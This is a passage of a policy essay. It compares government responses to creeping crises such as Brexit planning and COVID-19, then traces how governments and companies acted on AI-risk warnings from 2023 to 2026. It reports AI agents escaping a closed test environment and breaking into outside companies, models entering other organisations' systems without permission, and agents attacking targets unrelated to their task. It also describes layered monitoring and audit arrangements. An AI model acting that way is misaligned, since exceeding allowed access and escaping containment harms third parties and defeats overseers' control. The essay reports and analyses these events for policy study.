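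Operation Yellowhammer, the UK government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, disrupted preparations for a pandemic. In January 2019 the unit responsible for civil emergencies paused everything except this planning and a few essential activities. Northern Ireland stopped updating its guidance on how hospitals and care services would cope with a surge of patients, and had not restarted when COVID-19 appeared. According to the BBC's *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, the health department slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 strands of pandemic work, and the board overseeing preparations did not meet for a year.

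The inquiry concluded that the programme, already two years behind schedule, would have missed its deadline even without Brexit. It also blamed excessive bureaucracy, rapid staff turnover and a lack of outside scrutiny. Exercises since 2003 had repeatedly exposed the same weaknesses in testing, contact tracing and hospital capacity. But the programme was due in 2018, so even two years late it might have finished around the time the virus arrived, and a further delay could still have mattered a lot.

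Yellowhammer also left the government with about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to pandemic work, larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. The minister Oliver Dowden said this had made the UK "match fit". An emergency that diverts officials from another danger can still build capacity to handle that danger, provided both require similar resources. But a government that hired thousands of people to pay unemployment benefits, for example, would gain few who could assess an AI model.

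### Strain without a peak

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, use the term "creeping crisis" for a threat that grows slowly and never forces a decision. Smaller incidents foreshadow it, attention to it comes and goes, and authorities never fully deal with it. The Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, though it had been killing Americans for years.

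A creeping crisis gives authorities time, but they may not realise they need to use it. Treating a symptom can make matters worse, because people stop paying attention while the cause keeps growing. This might happen if an AI company quickly patched an embarrassing fault in its model. When the crisis breaks, authorities cannot claim they had no time to act, so the public loses trust in the institutions that should have prevented it. Boin and colleagues describe a "slow drip" of lost legitimacy, which leaves institutions weaker for the next crisis.

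Their work proposes a concept and research questions but does not measure how often slow threats go unaddressed. Their examples are threats that eventually became serious. Slow threats that officials dealt with early would attract less notice, so failures may seem more typical than they are.

The theory of threat rigidity suggests why prolonged strain might lead to worse decisions. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that people and organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on what they already know how to do. A ministry overwhelmed by unemployment, for example, might treat a warning about dangerous AI as one more problem for its retraining programme.

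Staw and colleagues based the theory on a review of earlier research, not new data. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of later work and found that researchers often strayed from the theory's core arguments. It is still unclear which kinds of threat cause rigidity and under what conditions.

The UK's four governments provide a rough check on the theory's claim about control. As the theory would predict, the UK government often sidelined its Cabinet during the pandemic, and a small group of ministers made Scotland's decisions. The Welsh Cabinet stayed fully involved and decided mostly by consensus. Yet Scotland did best in autumn 2020, while Wales acted late and had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four from August to December. Four governments are too few to prove much, but concentrated control evidently does not always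 lead to a worse response.

Lasting strain also uses up spare capacity. The National Health Service had run at full capacity every winter for more than a decade before the pandemic, so it had little room for a surge in patients. The emergencies unit was also stretched. Since 2009, officials had moved resources from other work to deal with at least 32 emergencies. Katharine Hammond, who gave evidence about the unit's work, said that less urgent work has to be set aside when there are many emergencies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the whole system was under "constant strain" and relied on stopping preparations for one emergency to concentrate on another.

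Gradual AI disruption mostly resembles this kind of strain. Job losses have so far come in small numbers across many industries, and each new model is only somewhat stronger than the last. Sudden shocks could still occur. A major AI-assisted cyberattack would come close to being a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and a recession that triggered years of postponed job cuts would compete for officials' time much as Yellowhammer did, even if AI had caused the cuts.

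There is less evidence on lasting strain than on sudden shocks, and much of it comes from one country. It suggests that preparation suffers most, because officials can postpone it without anyone noticing until the emergency arrives. This is bad for a gradual takeoff, where the extra years are useful mainly as time to prepare.

Governments sometimes prepare for slow threats. After bird flu began infecting people in Southeast Asia in 2003, American policymakers reorganised their plans for health emergencies and revised vaccine liability laws, although the virus never infected more than 120 people in a year. They could do this partly because the outbreak had not disrupted their own country. During a gradual takeoff, the AI progress that served as a warning to governments would also disrupt them.

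The inquiry wants the UK to protect preparation with fixed obligations, including a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and regular reports to Parliament with deadlines. These are harder for a government to drop quietly than an internal programme. For AI, they would have to be much more frequent. If the world economy doubled in four years, a government that tested its plans every three years might do so only once in that time.

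## How governments and companies acted on AI warnings from 2023 to 2026

COVID-19 is only an indirect guide to how governments will treat warnings about AI. Since 2023, governments have also received two clusters of warnings about AI itself. Scientists and executives issued the first in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and few people had lost work to it. The second began in July 2026, when most Americans worried about AI's effect on jobs, voters were rejecting data centres, and AI investment had become a noticeable part of the American economy.

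Comparing the two clusters can show whether the fear, local anger and investment boom that preceded any large job losses made governments less able or less willing to act. Job losses were still small in 2026, so the comparison cannot show how a government would behave during a labour shock.

### A pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government ordered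 one.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. Signing did not commit them to stopping or changing anything.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but governments also need time to write testing laws and hire people who can enforce them, and they could have started on both in 2023.

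Governments did respond to the new concern, though with nothing as drastic as a pause:

- In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangers before release.
- In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about training runs and share safety test results.
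- In November 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The UK also set up an institute to test models.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order held back innovation. Layoffs due to AI were not yet a national issue, so disruption does not explain this reversal, the most important of the period.

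Laws took longer but were harder to undo. The European Union added duties for the most capable general models to its AI Act, and they began to apply in August 2025, more than two years after the pause letter. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025. The 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for Anthropic, which has described how it could reach a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

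A president could impose a binding rule within months, but his successor removed it in a day. Legislators needed well over two years, which could take up most of a four-year doubling.

### Warnings from inside the companies

The warnings in 2026 came with evidence that earlier ones had lacked. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

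Other developers then disclosed problems too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and mentions a testing incident at Meta. The harm was limited. For the continuity argument, these were close to ideal warnings because they were real failures in weaker systems, with time left to learn from them.

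A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

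The frontier lab employees asked only for the ability to slow down, which was less than the 2023 pause letter had asked for. But many of them would have to carry out the slowdown themselves, whereas most signers of the 2023 letter were not training frontier models. OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter as a company. Its statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

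In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

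Amodei then called for a slowdown on 12 September, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, as METR's work at Anthropic also suggested. The second was that, in the OpenAI incident, a group of agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

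The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

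Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. A company that expects its rivals to catch up within months has little reason to take the second step alone, and several companies' safety rules already allow exceptions when rivals are careless. Still, much has changed since 2023. The head of a leading laboratory now wanted to slow down, based on observations of current models, and Altman publicly agreed. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

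Executives had not always acted on the evidence. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

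### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump replied to the warnings two days after Amodei's essay, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump grouped fears about AI with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

On 19 September, Trump announced an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force, and promised to appoint an AI czar. He was still calling the fears a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). The *Washington Examiner* reported on 4 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a "Super Intelligence Force", apparently the same body under Trump's preferred name for AI. A task force can gather expertise that a government will need later, but creating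 one does not restrict any developer.

The government's main response came on 29 September, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, or their deputies, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have independent board members oversee the whole arrangement. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways, which suggests that the summer's incidents influenced the text.

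The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the accord "a start". Five of the six companies had made much the same kind of voluntary safety promise to the Biden White House three years earlier, in 2023.

Trump's tone softened after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS he didn't "mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats. But he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

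Ten days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully, then rejected regulation again. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation".

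If Trump said "robust", he was taking back much of what he had told CBS, but if he said "globalist", he was mainly rejecting international oversight, which American policy already opposed. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that the US would press other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies. In both versions of the quote, Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle" AI, so he seems unlikely to support a law that could stop a training run.

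The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could shorten the response time in an emergency, but it would not oblige either country to stop anything.

### Writing a law after the incidents

Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

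The court requirement would have caused the most trouble in an emergency. Most AI warnings so far have come from ambiguous test results, which may not convince a judge that catastrophe is imminent. By the time the evidence was strong enough for a court, the developer might have finished training the model and its rivals might have built similar ones.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a tougher law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit the overall pace of AI development and the use of AI to improve itself. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the plan "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which suggests that states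 could set stricter rules.

Anthropic's own version of the wait is 14 days, and the proposed law would require one four to six times as long. The difference is consistent with Amodei's argument that pacing needs coordination. It also means that much of the restraint depends on a law that Congress has not passed.

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, published on the same day, did not specify a first limit. During the alarm of 2026, the leading companies asked for much less than the 2023 pause letter had, although they described the danger in far more detail.

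Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's call for regulation got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that legislation in Congress had largely stalled because Republicans followed Trump's lead, and that this could change when the Democrats take control in January 2027.

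Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto, and sees this as a chance for light rules instead of what he considers heavy-handed ones. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber, so a strong law would need many Republican votes or would need the president to change his mind.

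### How quickly action followed

The table pairs each warning with a notable measure that followed it, though not always the first. The measure was not necessarily a response to the warning. The 2026 accord appears twice because it followed several warnings.

| Warning | A notable measure that followed | Delay | Does it bind anyone? | Opponents' main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Seven companies' voluntary promises | 4 months | No | Rivalry, disbelief |
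| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Biden's executive order | 5 months | It did until January 2025 | Distrust, disbelief, cost to innovation |
| Testing incidents, from 21 July 2026 | White House accord | 10 weeks | No | Rivalry, disbelief |
| Employees' letter, 28 July 2026 | The same accord, which provides for audits but no means of slowing down | 9 weeks | No | Rivalry, distrust |
| Resignation, September 2026 | "AI Force" | Under 3 weeks | No | Distrust, disbelief |
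| Amodei's call, 12 September 2026 | Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators | Same day | Only Anthropic, by its own promise | Rivalry, distrust, disbelief |
| Amodei's plan and OpenAI's limits, 30 November 2026 | None by 5 December | Not known | No | Distrust, cost to innovation |

Companies made voluntary promises about seven weeks after the extinction statement in 2023 and ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure in 2026. The difference is too small to suggest that disruption had slowed them down.

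Binding action is harder to compare because Biden's order came 153 days after the extinction statement, and only 137 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure by 5 December 2026. Trump's opposition makes a similar order unlikely in the remaining 16 days, but that is a judgement about one president, and a law in 2027 would still be quick by the standards of the European Union or California.

Congress was slow to act, but the rest of the American government moved fast when it wanted to. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another of his kind, a comparison that fits Congress well enough.

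In November, after a spying scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data centre operators in five countries to obtain an American licence before exporting advanced chips to customers there. The government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Officials did these things in the middle of an election season and an investment boom, so they were not too overloaded to restrict AI. They chose not to act on the reasons for restricting it that the companies' employees and executives were giving.

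### Four reasons for refusing

Opponents gave four kinds of reason, three of which were already familiar in 2023. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used all three that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error, suggested that some executives wanted regulation to protect them from competitors, and called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk.

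Rivalry with China has been the most durable reason against restricting AI. Trump said in September that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and in November he told CBS that China had no restrictions like those under discussion in the United States, though China has regulated generative AI since 2023. At the Shenzhen summit, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His call is a reason to ask China whether it would join a slowdown, but not proof that it would.

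Trump and Sacks both distrusted AI company leaders who called for regulation, but for conflicting reasons. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", implying that something suspicious lay behind the request. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate, whereas Trump described rules that would bankrupt them.

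Some suspicion is fair, since rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect them from smaller ones. The companies had also been arguing about open-weight models, and Willison describes a letter defending such models that Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Anthropic called for a crackdown on rivals that train their models on the outputs of other companies' models on an industrial scale. A warning from a company with that much at stake deserves independent checking, which embedded evaluators would provide.

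Sacks had gone further in September, when he attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". He and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) timed for the election. This kind of distrust is very hard to answer with evidence, because to those who hold it, every new expert who gives a warning looks like another conspirator.

Disbelief in the risks faded faster than other objections to regulation. Trump called the risks a "hoax" in mid-September and acknowledged "bad elements" by mid-November, but he still opposed regulation, now mainly because of China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also described the risks as overblown. An advocate may spend months persuading a politician that the danger is real and then find that disbelief was never the main obstacle.

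Economic worry is the reason that has grown most since 2023. The investor Michael Burry, best known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, argued that Trump opposed a slowdown because he could not risk the economic collapse that would follow. *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), quotes Burry as calling AI construction the only thing holding up the economy. Burry is guessing at Trump's motives, and he has long been sceptical of the AI boom. Still, shares did slip on the Monday after Amodei's first essay as investors considered slower construction.

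Share prices fell much further in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

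Trump was broadly more hostile to regulation during the boom than after the fall. He called the danger a hoax while shares were still close to their peak, and CBS broadcast his remark about guardrails a few days after the worst day of the sell-off. Fear for the economy should have had the opposite effect. The election result probably affected him more. A longer or deeper fall might produce the effect that Burry describes, especially if households began to lose their savings.

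### How much did disruption matter?

Rivalry, distrust and disbelief were already obstacles in 2023, before the layoffs and the data centre protests. Trump also revoked Biden's order before either had become a national issue. The weak response of 2026 therefore does not prove that gradual disruption stops governments from acting.

Disruption may have worsened two of these obstacles. Trump described a single conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers", which let him present a warning about losing control of AI and a complaint about an electricity bill as one partisan campaign. A coalition of everyone angry about AI gains votes, but it also makes the technical warnings easier to dismiss. The more the economy depends on AI investment, the more a government has to lose by slowing AI down, as Jedlička's account of an "AI-loyalist" bloc would predict.

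The same anger may have made action easier. Stanton reports the view that voters used the midterms to show they were unhappy about AI, and Democratic leaders have joined the calls for legislation. If the new Congress passes a law on catastrophic risk in 2027, people who voted over jobs and electricity prices will deserve part of the credit. If it passes only retraining grants, or if Trump vetoes everything stronger, little will have come of this opportunity to legislate.

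These findings rest on very few cases. Between 2023 and 2026, AI became far more capable, the evidence of danger shifted from forecasts to real incidents, the US presidency changed hands, and investment rose sharply. Any of these changes could explain a difference in the response, and two clusters of warnings are too few to separate their effects. The 2026 warnings were also not independent of one another. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Amodei cited the same incident, so the five rows for that year amount to one long episode.

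The table also includes only warnings that became public. The warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed are known only because someone told a newspaper, and there may be many similar ones that nobody disclosed. Leaving those out probably makes institutions look more responsive than they are.

Comparing dates within 2026 avoids some of these problems, because the labour market changed little between September and November while Trump's public position changed considerably. Politics can evidently shift much faster than disruption does, in either direction. Comparing countries would help more, because every government learned about the same incidents in the same weeks, but their economies differ in how much they depend on AI and how many jobs they have lost to it. If the governments that depended least on AI investment acted soonest, that would be much better evidence that economic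 dependence delays action than anything the US government did in 2026.
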